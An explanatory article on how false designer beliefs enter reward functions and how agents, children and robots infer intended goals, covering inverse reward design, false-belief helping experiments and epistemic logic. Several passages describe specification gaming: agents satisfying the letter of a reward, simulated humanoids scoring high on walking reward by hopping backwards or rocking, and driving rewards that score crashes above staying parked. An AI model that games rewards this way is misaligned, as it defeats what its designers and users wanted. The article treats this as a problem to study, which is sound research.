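# Inferring what a designer wanted when the designer was wrong about the world

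## How false beliefs get into a reward

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what an agent does or brings about. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent (a program or a robot) tries out actions and settles on whatever behaviour collects the most reward. The designer writes the reward based on beliefs about the agent's surroundings, including what the agent can do there, what causes what, and how often things go wrong. If those beliefs are false, a reward that fits them perfectly can still produce something the designer never wanted.

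An agent that receives such a reward could follow it literally, or it could try to infer the intended goal, meaning the outcome the designer wanted when writing the reward. To infer that goal, the agent has to assume something about what the designer believed. It is easier to assume that the designer's beliefs were accurate than to model those beliefs, including the false ones. People model one another's beliefs all the time, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

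Designers now have language models write much of the reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that follow a common loop. A language model drafts reward code from a task description and information about the environment, often its source code. An algorithm then trains an agent on each draft, and the language model revises the code based on how the agent performed. A model that reads the source code is less likely to be wrong about the environment than a person working from memory, but the task description still reflects the beliefs of the person who wrote it, including any false ones.

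### Two switches

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that faces two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the task ends after a single press. Suppose the left switch leads to the unsafe state. The designer wants the agent to end up safe but believes the left switch is the safe one, and so writes a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. The paper also builds on this example with a theorem about rewards that cannot work in both the designer's picture of the world and the real one.

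The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward and a discount factor. Here the states are the starting position, the safe end state and the unsafe end state, and the actions are the two presses. The dynamics determine which state follows each action in each state, so here they are the wiring. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less, and it has no effect here because the agent presses only once. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. If we exclude random choices, the agent has two policies: press left or press right.

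The written reward is the reward function the designer gave, which here awards a point for pressing left. The designer's model is the environment as the designer believes it to be, with the left switch wired to safety, and in that model nothing is wrong with the written reward. The true model is the environment as it is, or the agent's best estimate of it, with the left switch wired to danger. The two models have the same states and actions and differ only in their dynamics.

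### Three readings of one reward

Literal obedience means maximising the written reward in the true model. The agent presses the left switch, collects its point and ends up in the unsafe state. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, such as a student copying someone else's homework to get the marks. Unlike the student, who finds a way round the task, the agent makes exactly the press the designer expected, and only the result is different.

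Under true-world inference, the agent treats the reward as evidence about the goal and assumes that the designer's model of the world is correct. Because the designer rewarded the left switch, which leads to the unsafe state, the agent concludes that the designer wants the unsafe state. It presses the same switch as before, but the goal it has learned is worse than the press. On a panel wired differently, it would look for the unsafe state, while a literal agent would only look for a left switch.

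Belief-based inference means looking for the goal that would make the designer's choice sensible in the designer's model. In that model the left switch leads to safety, so the agent infers that the designer wants safety. The agent then consults the true model, finds that the right switch leads to safety, and presses it, giving up the point.

The last two readings, true-world and belief-based inference, address the same general problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) defines it as inferring the true reward from the written one, a set of candidate rewards and the decision problem the designer had in mind. For that decision problem, an agent using true-world inference puts in the actual wiring, while one using belief-based inference puts in the wiring the designer imagined.

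### Weighing a strange goal against a mistake

Perhaps, though, the designer really does want the unsafe state, for a crash test, say, and knows the wiring perfectly well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, lets the agent weigh the two stories against each other. For a goal G, a belief B about the wiring and a written reward R, with goal and belief independent of each other:

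P(G | R) ∝ P(G) × Σ_B P(B) × P(R | G, B)

Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that the designer wants safety, and allows a 10% chance that the designer believes the wiring is the reverse of what it is. The designer always rewards whichever switch they believe leads to the state they want. There are then four possible combinations of what the designer wants and what they believe about the wiring.

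| Intended goal | Designer's belief about the wiring | Prior probability | Reward on the left switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Correct | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | No |
| Safe state | Reversed | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | Yes |
| Unsafe state | Correct | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | Yes |
| Unsafe state | Reversed | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | No |

Only two rows fit the reward the designer wrote. Their probabilities sum to 0.108, of which safety accounts for 0.099. The posterior probability that the designer wants safety is therefore 0.099/0.108, or about 0.92. The probability that the designer has the wiring reversed rises from 0.1 to the same value, because a designer who wants safety would reward the left switch only by mistake.

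True-world inference does the same calculation but gives zero probability to the designer being mistaken about the world. The row for a safety-minded designer who has the wiring backwards therefore drops to zero. The agent, which had been 99% confident that the designer did not want the unsafe state, becomes certain that the designer does.

In odds, 99 to 1 in favour of safety times 1 to 9 in favour of a mistake gives 11 to 1. More generally, let p be the prior probability of the goal that a mistaken designer would have, and q the probability of the mistake. The agent should think the mistake more likely than the strange goal whenever p + q is greater than 1. With p at 0.99, a one-in-a-hundred chance of error makes the two equally likely. If the agent puts the chance of error at only one in a thousand, its probability for safety falls to about 0.09, so too much faith in the designer is nearly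 as harmful here as ignoring error altogether. Even a probability of 0.92 leaves one chance in twelve that the designer meant what the reward literally brings about, so an agent that can ask probably should.

In a harmless version of the example, the left switch opens the study and the right switch opens the kitchen, and the agent thinks the designer is equally likely to want either room. The designer again rewards the left switch, so the designer either knows the wiring and wants the study (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) or has it backwards and wants the kitchen (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The posterior for the kitchen is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, which is the probability the agent gave to the designer being wrong about the wiring before it read the reward. The agent will press the left switch, as it would under true-world inference, and one designer in ten will get the wrong room.

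So modelling the designer's beliefs is not enough by itself. At the dangerous panel, the inference depended on the figure of 0.99, which came from general knowledge of what people want rather than from the reward. Knowledge of what the designer believes can also support the inference. If the agent has watched the designer consult an out-of-date wiring diagram and puts the chance of reversal at 0.95, the posterior for the kitchen is also 0.95. Without either kind of knowledge, the agent has two explanations that fit the reward equally well, and a second reward for the left switch would not distinguish them. A preference for simple explanations does not settle such questions either, according to a 2018 impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann, cited in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

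Skalse and Abate study inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour instead of from a written reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They suppose that a person plans with one set of dynamics while the algorithm assumes another. They prove that, however close the two sets are, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to lie within 0.5 of the person's real one, and 0.5 is already a very large error. The result holds for all three standard models of how people choose actions.

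A coin flip illustrates the reason. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal chance. If the reward for A rises by a million points and the reward for B falls by a million, the action's expected value stays the same, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward includes this change. If the real odds are 51 to 49 in favour of A, the same change adds 20,000 points to the action's expected value. This is a worst case, and most people's rewards contain no such extreme values. Skalse and Abate note that the problem may be smaller if the algorithm rules out such rewards beforehand without also ruling out the true one. This again requires prior knowledge of goals. The result is also a reason to be careful with belief-based inference, because an agent that guesses the designer's model slightly wrong has also assumed the wrong dynamics.

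### Rewarding the outcome itself

A simpler way to solve the two-switch problem is for the designer to give the point for reaching the safe state rather than for pressing a particular switch. An agent that knows the true wiring then presses the right switch. The designer expected the other one and may be surprised, but gets what they wanted, and the agent doesn't have to model anyone's beliefs.

Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning recommends roughly this: the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, and leave out how. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out why it helps. Their starting point is reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses for progress so that an agent learns faster. One form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged:

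r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and Φ scores how promising each state is. A problem arises when a designer attaches the bonus to the action and calculates it from the state the action is supposed to lead to, rather than the state it does lead to. If the two states differ, the agent collects a bonus for progress it has not made. The point for pressing the left switch is a bonus of this kind. It belongs to the safe state, but the designer attached it to the press because pressing the switch led to the safe state in the designer's model.

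Fu and colleagues consider a true reward that depends only on the state, and an algorithm that recovers another reward that also depends only on the state. They prove that if the recovered reward gives the best behaviour under one set of dynamics, it does so under any dynamics, given a mild condition on how the states connect. They also prove that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

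They tested the idea in a small maze. During training, the path to the goal went around the left side of a wall; afterwards, they moved the wall so that only the right side was open. The agent consistently reached the goal when their method learned a reward that depended only on states, but it kept trying the blocked path when the reward also depended on actions. In a second test, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run and then disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the robot still moved forward and scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained directly on the true reward. A rival method failed this test even with a state-only reward, so using that form of reward was not enough by itself.

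An outcome reward also requires the designer to be able to measure the outcome. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward on these tasks, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this was not an accident of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward. A designer who rewards the signs of walking relies on the belief that only walking produces them.

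### Four ways the harm comes about

False beliefs get into rewards by at least four routes.

- The designer rewards a means to the goal: a point for pressing the left switch.
- The designer leaves out what seemed impossible: no penalty for jumping onto the table, because surely the robot cannot jump.
- The designer leaves out what seemed inevitable: a request for tea with no mention of water.
- The designer sets a trade-off by wrong probabilities: a small penalty for crashing, because crashes will hardly ever happen.

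Rewarding a means to the goal is the best documented way that false beliefs get into a reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that 13 rewarded ways of driving in addition to results, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Each of these rewards reflects a belief about good driving that is often true, but fails when a pedestrian is behaving erratically and the safe thing to do is change lanes.

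Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched people make this mistake. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a creature in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the creature to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for not being hungry would have been enough, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added something more, typically a bonus for not being thirsty.

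When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant's reward made it best to stay by the water and never eat. In the smaller of the two grids, the worst-case walk takes nine steps, and the creature completes it without becoming thirsty only about 39% of the time, compared with 73% for the three-step walk between neighbouring corners. The bonus for drinking works if the food is near the water, so its success depends on the environment's dynamics.

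Booth and colleagues attribute most of these failures to an error of reasoning. Designers tended to rank states from best to worst without adding up the reward the agent would collect over time, a mistake that even someone with no false beliefs about the grid could make. An agent can't easily tell such a mistake from a false belief, because both can lead a designer to write the same reward.

Omissions are harder to study because they leave nothing in the reward to examine. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may leave out states they think the agent will never reach, as well as those they think it is bound to reach. The tea example comes from *Goal Alignment*, their other 2024 paper. They argue that a user who asks a household robot for tea will never specify water, because the user cannot imagine tea without it. Asking "is that everything?" will not bring it out either. A literal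 agent assumes the designer does not care about anything the reward leaves out, which is reasonable if the designer considered the matter and let it go, but not if the designer believed the question could not arise.

A designer's wrong probabilities get into a reward when the designer picks its numbers by imagining the behavior that will result. Suppose a driving agent gets 1 for a finished trip, 0 for leaving the car parked and −10 for a crash. If it crashes with probability x, its expected reward for setting out is (1 − x) − 10x, which stays above zero until x reaches one in eleven. A designer who thinks crashes are extremely rare may think −10 is a large enough penalty, but the agent, facing the real odds, will accept up to one crash for every ten trips it finishes. If the designer had instead asked how bad a crash is compared with a missed trip, they would not have needed any opinion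 about crash rates.

Knox and colleagues ran this kind of check on nine published driving rewards. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to staying parked. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. By their rough estimate, the stricter of the two would still score driving higher for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and they exempted it from the comparison with real roads.

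None of this shows that the designers were wrong about crash rates. A light penalty can be deliberate, since an untrained car that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. A penalty chosen that way suits the car's crash rate during training. As the car improves, the penalty would generally have to rise to have the same effect.

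## Helping someone who looks in the wrong box

A man is trying to open an empty box. Either he wants to open an empty box, which would be odd, or he is wrong about what is inside. Someone who wants to help him has to decide which, just like the agent whose designer rewarded the wrong switch, but the evidence is an action rather than a written reward. Developmental psychologists have built an experiment around this scene with small children as the helpers, and engineers have since used robots instead.

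### The caterpillar in the box

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009), a man plays happily with a stuffed caterpillar and then puts it into one of two boxes. A second experimenter moves the caterpillar to the other box and locks both boxes with a wooden pin. The child has already learned how the pin works, but the man has not. For half of the children, the second experimenter moves the toy as a secret trick while the man is out of the room fetching his keys. For the other half, he stays and watches, looking away only to tie his shoes while she locks each box. In both conditions, he then goes to the box where he first put the toy, tugs at the lid without opening it and sits back looking puzzled.

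In both conditions, the man tugs at the empty box while the caterpillar is in the other one. If he watched the caterpillar being moved, he knows the box is empty and must want it open for some other reason, so the child should open it for him. If he missed the move, he presumably wants the caterpillar, and the child should fetch it from the other box. A child who used true-world inference, and so assumed that the man knew where everything was, would open the empty box both times.

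| Age | Children | Man watched: child chose the box he tried | Man was away: child chose the box with the toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 24 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 18 months | 50 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| 16 months | 50 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

The two older groups chose a box according to what the man had seen. The 16-month-olds tended to do the same, but when the man had watched the move they did no better than chance, perhaps because they found it hard to resist the caterpillar. These figures exclude infants who never helped (18 of the 18-month-olds and 26 of the 16-month-olds) and those who helped only with a parent beside them (another 10 and 22). Including the parent-assisted infants hardly changes the percentages.

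One two-and-a-half-year-old told the man where the toy was as he walked back into the room. He pulled at the old box anyway, as the script required, and she opened it for him. Buttelmann and colleagues excluded her because she had in effect moved herself from one condition to the other. Her response still made sense, because once she had corrected his belief, his tug at the empty box could no longer mean that he was looking for the toy.

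A child might manage this by noticing only that the man doesn't know where the toy caterpillar is, without crediting him with a specific false belief. Buttelmann and colleagues argue that noticing his ignorance would not be enough. If the man had no idea where the caterpillar was, the child would have no reason to connect it with his tugging at the box. The child makes that connection by supposing that he thinks the caterpillar is inside.

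### Whether the children needed his beliefs

Other laboratories have had mixed success replicating the original results. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois gave a modified false-belief version of the task to 41 infants aged 18 months and then to a larger group of 97, and gave a true-belief version to another 33 infants. They failed to reproduce the original pattern. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues, in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, put the success rate in the false-belief task at 37% in the first experiment and 58% in the second, neither above chance. The infants sat at a table with the boxes close by, because so many children in the original study had never crossed the room to help. Buttelmann and two other researchers objected that placing the boxes within easy reach encourages children to grab before thinking. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues reply that few children grabbed at both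 boxes at once, as impulsive children might. In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) found results consistent with the original findings in their two helping tasks, but not in their looking-time tasks.

Even a perfect replication would not settle what the children were thinking. Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues, in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, noticed while rehearsing the procedure that the two conditions feel different. When the adult is away, the second experimenter dares to move the toy only in secret, so the toy seems to belong to the adult, who was just enjoying it and will surely want it back. The secrecy also resembles hide-and-seek. An adult who watches without complaint as someone else takes the toy seems to have lost interest in it. A child could respond to any of this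 without considering what the adult believes.

Priewasser and colleagues call this kind of reasoning teleology. A teleologist, in their sense, looks for reasons in the facts of the situation rather than in anyone's mind. When it starts to rain at a birthday party, for example, the cake ought to be under shelter, and a child can see that and carry it there without considering what anyone thinks.

The researchers first repeated the original two-box experiment with 28 children aged 20 to 32 months. In the false-belief condition, 13 of 14 directed the adult to the toy, including two who first opened the empty box to show that nothing was in it. In the true-belief condition, only 6 of 14 helped with the empty box, compared with 30 of 37 in the original study. Most of the 14 seemed not to know what the adult wanted from them.

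A further version of the experiment added a third box. The toy moves from box A to box B as before, box C stays empty, and the adult comes back and tries to open C. An adult who put the toy in A has no reason to look for it in C. Children who work out the goal from the adult's beliefs should therefore conclude that the adult wants something else, and help open C. Children who expect the adult to want the toy back should go to B.

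Of the 26 children whose adult was out of the room during the move, 18 went to B, 6 to C and 2 to A. When the adult had watched the move, 8 of 27 went to B and 12 to C. Priewasser and colleagues tested each theory's prediction for the false-belief group against a baseline of no preference between B and C. Compared with that baseline, the result was about 1,300 times less likely under the belief-based account and about 18 times more likely under their own.

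The philosopher Pierre Jacob has defended the original interpretation, for instance in Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*. One of his objections is that the adult at box C is still wrong about where the toy is and seems eager to have it, so a child who understands this may decide that handing over the toy is the most useful thing to do. Priewasser and two co-authors reply that children should then fetch the toy more often when the adult tries A, where the false belief explains the attempt, than when the adult tries C. The proportions were 63% for A and 69% for C. They concede that the adult's ignorance may matter, since somebody who knows where the toy is needs no help finding it. The third box is therefore evidence against the claim that children must attribute a false belief, though they may still notice what someone has missed.

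If Priewasser and colleagues are right, the children choose the correct box by combining a strong expectation of what the adult wants with their own knowledge of where it is, so they don't need to consider the adult's beliefs. The 99% prior for safety had a similar effect at the switches. A helper who reasons this way does well when people want the usual things but badly when a well-informed person wants something unusual. In the two-box replication, the children were least sure of themselves in that last condition.

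Researchers still disagree about whether children under about four understand false beliefs. From about that age, children can reliably say where a mistaken person will look. Much of the evidence for younger children comes from where they look and for how long, and some of those results have not replicated. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) did not reproduce the result of a looking task for two-year-olds, and concludes that the method does not reliably get children to predict actions in the first place. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports a large study run across many laboratories by researchers from both sides of the dispute. The eye movements of 703 adults differed depending on whether the person they watched knew something or not, but those of 521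 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Telling knowledge from ignorance should be easier than understanding false belief, but the study measured looking and not helping, so it does not settle what Buttelmann's children were doing.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) take a middle position. They propose that toddlers first understand beliefs in a practical way, by responding to a misinformed person in front of them, and only at preschool age begin to judge that the person's belief is false. On this view, a child could help someone who looks in the wrong box long before being able to explain why.

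### Possible worlds and an unseen move

How a robot helps at the boxes can be less open to dispute, because its designers can write down what each person believes. They can do this with dynamic epistemic logic, which tracks several people's beliefs as events change the facts around them. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* applies this logic to the Sally-Anne task, a standard test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where Sally believes the marble is.

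In this logic a possible world is a description of the relevant facts, which here means where the marble is. The model marks one world as the actual one. For each person it also has a set of arrows, running from each world to the worlds that the person would consider possible there. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world their arrows lead to:

(M, w) ⊨ B_i φ if and only if (M, v) ⊨ φ for every world v such that w R_i v

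Here M is the model, w is the world where we ask the question, R_i is the set of arrows for person i, and B_i φ means that i believes φ. Before Anne touches the marble, the model needs only one world. In that world the marble is in the basket, and each person has an arrow from the world back to itself. Both people believe the marble is in the basket, and each believes that the other believes it.

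Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give a rule for what happens next:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Leave the first copy alone. In the second, change the facts to match the event, and mark the actual world there.
3. For everyone who saw the event, keep the arrows of the second copy inside the second copy.
4. For everyone who missed it, point those arrows at the first copy instead.

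The first copy preserves the world as it looked to anyone who was absent. Applied to Anne's move, the rule gives two worlds.

| World | Marble | Sally considers possible | Anne considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | In the box | w₂ | w₁ |
| w₂ | In the basket | w₂ | w₂ |

Sally's only arrow from the actual world leads to w₂, so she believes that the marble is in the basket. Following Anne's arrow and then Sally's also leads to w₂, so Anne believes that Sally believes this. Following Sally's arrow and then Anne's leads to w₂ too, so Sally believes that Anne also believes the marble is still in the basket.

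If Sally had secretly watched through a window, she would know that the marble was in the box, but Anne would wrongly believe that Sally thought it was in the basket. The same notation can represent this case, and it has no fixed limit on how many levels of beliefs about beliefs it can include.

Bolander also discusses a principle under which no agent could pass the test:

B_a φ → B_a B_b φ

In words, whatever agent a believes, a thinks b believes too. If a is the agent and b is the designer, this is true-world inference written as a law of logic. Suppose the agent believes the marble is not in the basket and tries to add the belief that Sally thinks it is. By the principle, the agent must also believe that Sally thinks it is not there. The agent would then be attributing contradictory beliefs to her, which the model rules out because every person considers at least one world possible. So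 the agent cannot represent Sally's mistake, however much evidence it collects.

Dissing and Bolander ran the logic on Pepper, a humanoid robot, which watches two people move coloured cubes between three lidded boxes. Two cameras on tripods follow the people's faces and hands, and printed markers identify the cubes and boxes. When a hand comes close enough to a cube, the system records that the person has picked it up. If the cube then disappears into a box, the system records where the person put it. When someone enters or leaves the room, the system updates its record of who can see whom. When asked where a person believes the red cube is, the robot names the box that makes the corresponding formula true. Dissing and Bolander also show the robot offering information, unprompted, to a person who needs it.

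### From a belief to a goal

Passing the Sally-Anne task requires less inference than helping with the caterpillar, because the question already includes Sally's goal, whereas the children helping the man had to work out what he wanted. Bolander deliberately ignores goals, following the usual reading of the task, though he notes that Sally might suspect the marble had moved if she knew that Anne wanted it.

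In slides for a talk, Bolander and Hansen (2020) say that to help an adult as a child does, a robot must be able to plan, recognise the adult's goal, and take the adult's perspective while planning. They tick off planning and perspective-taking, but describe goal recognition as only partly solved with the techniques of the time.

Epistemic planning is a way to take someone's perspective while planning. An ordinary planner searches for a sequence of actions that changes the physical facts in the desired way. In epistemic planning, the state also includes what each agent knows or believes, so telling Sally where the marble is counts as a useful step even though nothing in the room moves. For planning in full dynamic epistemic logic, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Restricted versions avoid this problem, but they typically forbid actions that leave anyone more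 uncertain, which excludes most false-belief tasks.

In plan recognition, an observer takes each goal a person might have, works out how a sensible person would pursue it, and keeps the goals whose plans match what the person did. Shvo, McIlraith and colleagues extended this to epistemic plan recognition, in which the observer also reasons about what the person believes and so can start each plan from the world as the person believes it to be. Suppose the man with the caterpillar might want either to get the toy or to open the first box for its own sake. If the plans start from the real state of the room, getting the toy means going to the second box, so his tug at the first one rules that goal out. But his tug is consistent with wanting the toy if the plans start from the room as he last saw it, when the toy was in the first box.

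With that inference, the robot can plan its help from the actual state of the room. It might fetch the toy or tell the man where it is. Shvo, McIlraith and colleagues also took this further step in work on robotic assistance through theory of mind. The robot needs the man's belief to interpret his tug, but its help has to work with the toy where it actually is. If the robot also planned its help from his beliefs, it would help him tug at the empty box.

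As in the switches example, the robot still needs prior expectations about what people want, because a mistaken man might also want the first box open for its own sake. Priewasser and colleagues think the children were relying on such expectations all along.

### Robots that hand things over

Years before Pepper, Leonardo, a furry robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped people in this way by simpler means. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, gave it a separate set of beliefs for each person it met. Whenever Leonardo perceived something, it updated its own beliefs and those it kept for anyone who could have perceived it too. In a demonstration described in Science News' *Body In Mind*, Leonardo watched Matt Berlin, one of the researchers, hide cookies in one of two boxes. A swap made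 while Berlin was away changed Leonardo's own beliefs but not the ones it kept for him. When he came back and went to the wrong box, Leonardo handed him what he was looking for.

Dissing and Bolander point out that Leonardo's method covers only what people believe about the physical world, while theirs also covers beliefs about other people's beliefs. Leonardo's method is enough for helping someone at a box, because the helper needs to know where the man thinks the caterpillar is and can usually ignore what he thinks the other experimenter thinks.

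Both robots worked with a few objects in a prepared room. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test in simulated homes, where a robot has to watch people continuously and decide for itself when to step in. In one example, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should leave him alone while he is busy with other things, but fetch the apple from the refrigerator when he looks for it and cannot find it.

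The rule is to intervene only when the false belief, or a goal the person has not stated, is blocking the task. This avoids unwanted help. Dissing and Bolander imagine an office robot that keeps telling employees where things are when they already know or aren't looking for them, and expect it to be very annoying. The rule works for lost apples because a failed search does little harm. It would work badly for the two switches, because the first sign that the belief mattered would be the unsafe state.

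Off-the-shelf models did poorly on the test. GPT-5.4 completed the most tasks, 3.8%, and intervened at the right time in about 11% of the episodes that called for it. Most of the other models completed none. They were nearly perfect at staying quiet when nobody needed help, mainly because they almost always stayed quiet. One of them, OneThinker, never intervened, so it scored 0% on necessary interventions and 100% on necessary silences, for an average of 50%.

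Zhang and colleagues' own system, MindClaw, completed 14.4% of the tasks and intervened on time in about 36% of the episodes that required it. It keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it is. A separate component, the trigger, reads the table and decides whether to update it, reason about the person, act or do nothing. Newer models have come out since Zhang and colleagues ran these tests, so the figures are better evidence of how hard the task was for the models they used than of what is possible now.

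Without the table, MindClaw completed no tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the missing record of people's beliefs. But the table also holds the real locations of objects, and a robot with no record of where the apple is will struggle to fetch it, however well it tracks David's beliefs. Deleting only the entries for people's beliefs would distinguish between the two explanations, much as the third box did for the children.

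Another of their tests, which bears more directly on beliefs, removed a set of rules that MindClaw had drawn from earlier successes and failures, such as when to record a new belief. Task completion fell to 3.1%, and the trigger did nothing in 61% of the cases where it should have created an entry for a person's belief. A large part of the problem thus arose before any reasoning about beliefs, when the system failed to detect that someone had formed one worth recording.

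### A record of what the person saw

Every one of these helpers could observe how the mistake came about. The children saw the man leave. Leonardo and Pepper watched who was present for each move, and MindClaw observes the household from the beginning of the episode. Pepper's version also assumes that everyone in the room sees everything that happens there and notices when somebody comes or goes. Dissing and Bolander prove that their robot will pass any false-belief task built from the actions it supports, provided it perceives everything correctly.

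The proof concerns the beliefs in the model, and these follow a rule that people believe what they saw, remember it, and infer nothing further. A real Sally might know Anne's habits and check the box first. An adult who watched the caterpillar move might have forgotten by the time he returns, a possibility Priewasser and her co-authors raise when they discuss why someone might try an empty box. A helper who relied on a perfect record of what he saw would then infer the wrong goal, while a child who simply assumed that he wanted his toy would be right.

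An agent rarely has this kind of record of how a designer's beliefs about an environment were formed. They may come from documentation, earlier projects or a guess, often from before the agent existed, so the agent can't point to a moment when the designer missed a change. The man at the box also shows his mistake by tugging at the lid and looking puzzled. A designer who has written a reward for the wrong switch has no reason to look puzzled, because they have not yet seen anything go wrong.

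## A reward written for a world without lava

The environments where a designer tested an agent are one record of the designer's beliefs. Inverse reward design, a method for recovering the true reward from the written one, depends on that record. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues explain the method with an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that has to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains the robot to recognise both and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The robot behaves well on her test ground, but is then used somewhere with lava. Its terrain recognition was not trained on lava, so it produces meaningless output. The reward turns that output into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into the lava.

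Alice left lava out of her reward because she never imagined the robot would meet any. She has no false belief about dirt or grass, and her reward is good for the world she had in mind.

### The written reward as evidence

The method's one assumption is that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment. A robot that accepts this can treat Alice's reward as evidence about how she wants it to drive on grass and dirt, but has no reason to treat the reward as evidence about anything else.

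To make this precise, the researchers describe each route by its features, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses. A reward is a list of weights, one per feature, and the value of a route is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The probability that a designer who wants w writes w̃ is then:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(v)) dv

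Here M̃ is the training environment, and φ(w̃) is the average features of the robot's behaviour when it pursues w̃ in that environment. The product w·φ(w̃) is how much the designer would really like what the written reward produces there. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the designer picks a good reward. At β = 0 they write one at random, and when β is large they almost always choose one of the best. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up the same quantity for every reward v the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior probability of w gives the posterior, up to a constant.

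Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare this with how people understand one another. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. In the formula, Z(w) is the term that compares the reward the designer wrote with those the designer could have written instead.

### Three candidates and two routes

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across four cells of dirt and the other across three cells of grass. To keep the calculation short, suppose Alice has only two written rewards to choose from, one for each route. She picks the one that sends the robot along the dirt. The robot starts with three equally likely candidates for what she wants. It has no information that lava is dangerous, so one candidate makes lava valuable.

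| Candidate | Dirt cell | Grass cell | Lava cell | Dirt route | Grass route | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is bad | −1 | −2 | −11 | −4 | −6 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Lava is good | −1 | −2 | +9 | −4 | −6 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Grass is fine | −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 | −3 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With β at 1, a designer who holds either of the first two candidates would choose the dirt reward with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. A designer who holds the third, and so doesn't mind grass, would choose it with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻³), or 0.27. Alice's choice is therefore evidence against the third candidate, and the evidence is stronger if the robot uses a larger β, which assumes that she chooses more reliably.

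The first two candidates have the same likelihood for any β. Each route on the training map has the same value under both, so the numerator and Z are also the same. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays where the robot started, and testing on a hundred more maps without lava would not change it.

The robot would reach the same posterior if Alice had thought of lava and written a penalty of 100 for it, as long as she never tested the penalty. The calculation uses her reward only to work out how the robot behaves on the training map, where the penalty has no effect. This is sensible when the weight on lava is an accident of how she trained the terrain recognition, but it ignores information if she chose the number on purpose.

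### Why the sum is hard

Z has two terms when there are only two possible written rewards. A real designer could write infinitely many, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find φ(v) for each one. The researchers tried two approximations.

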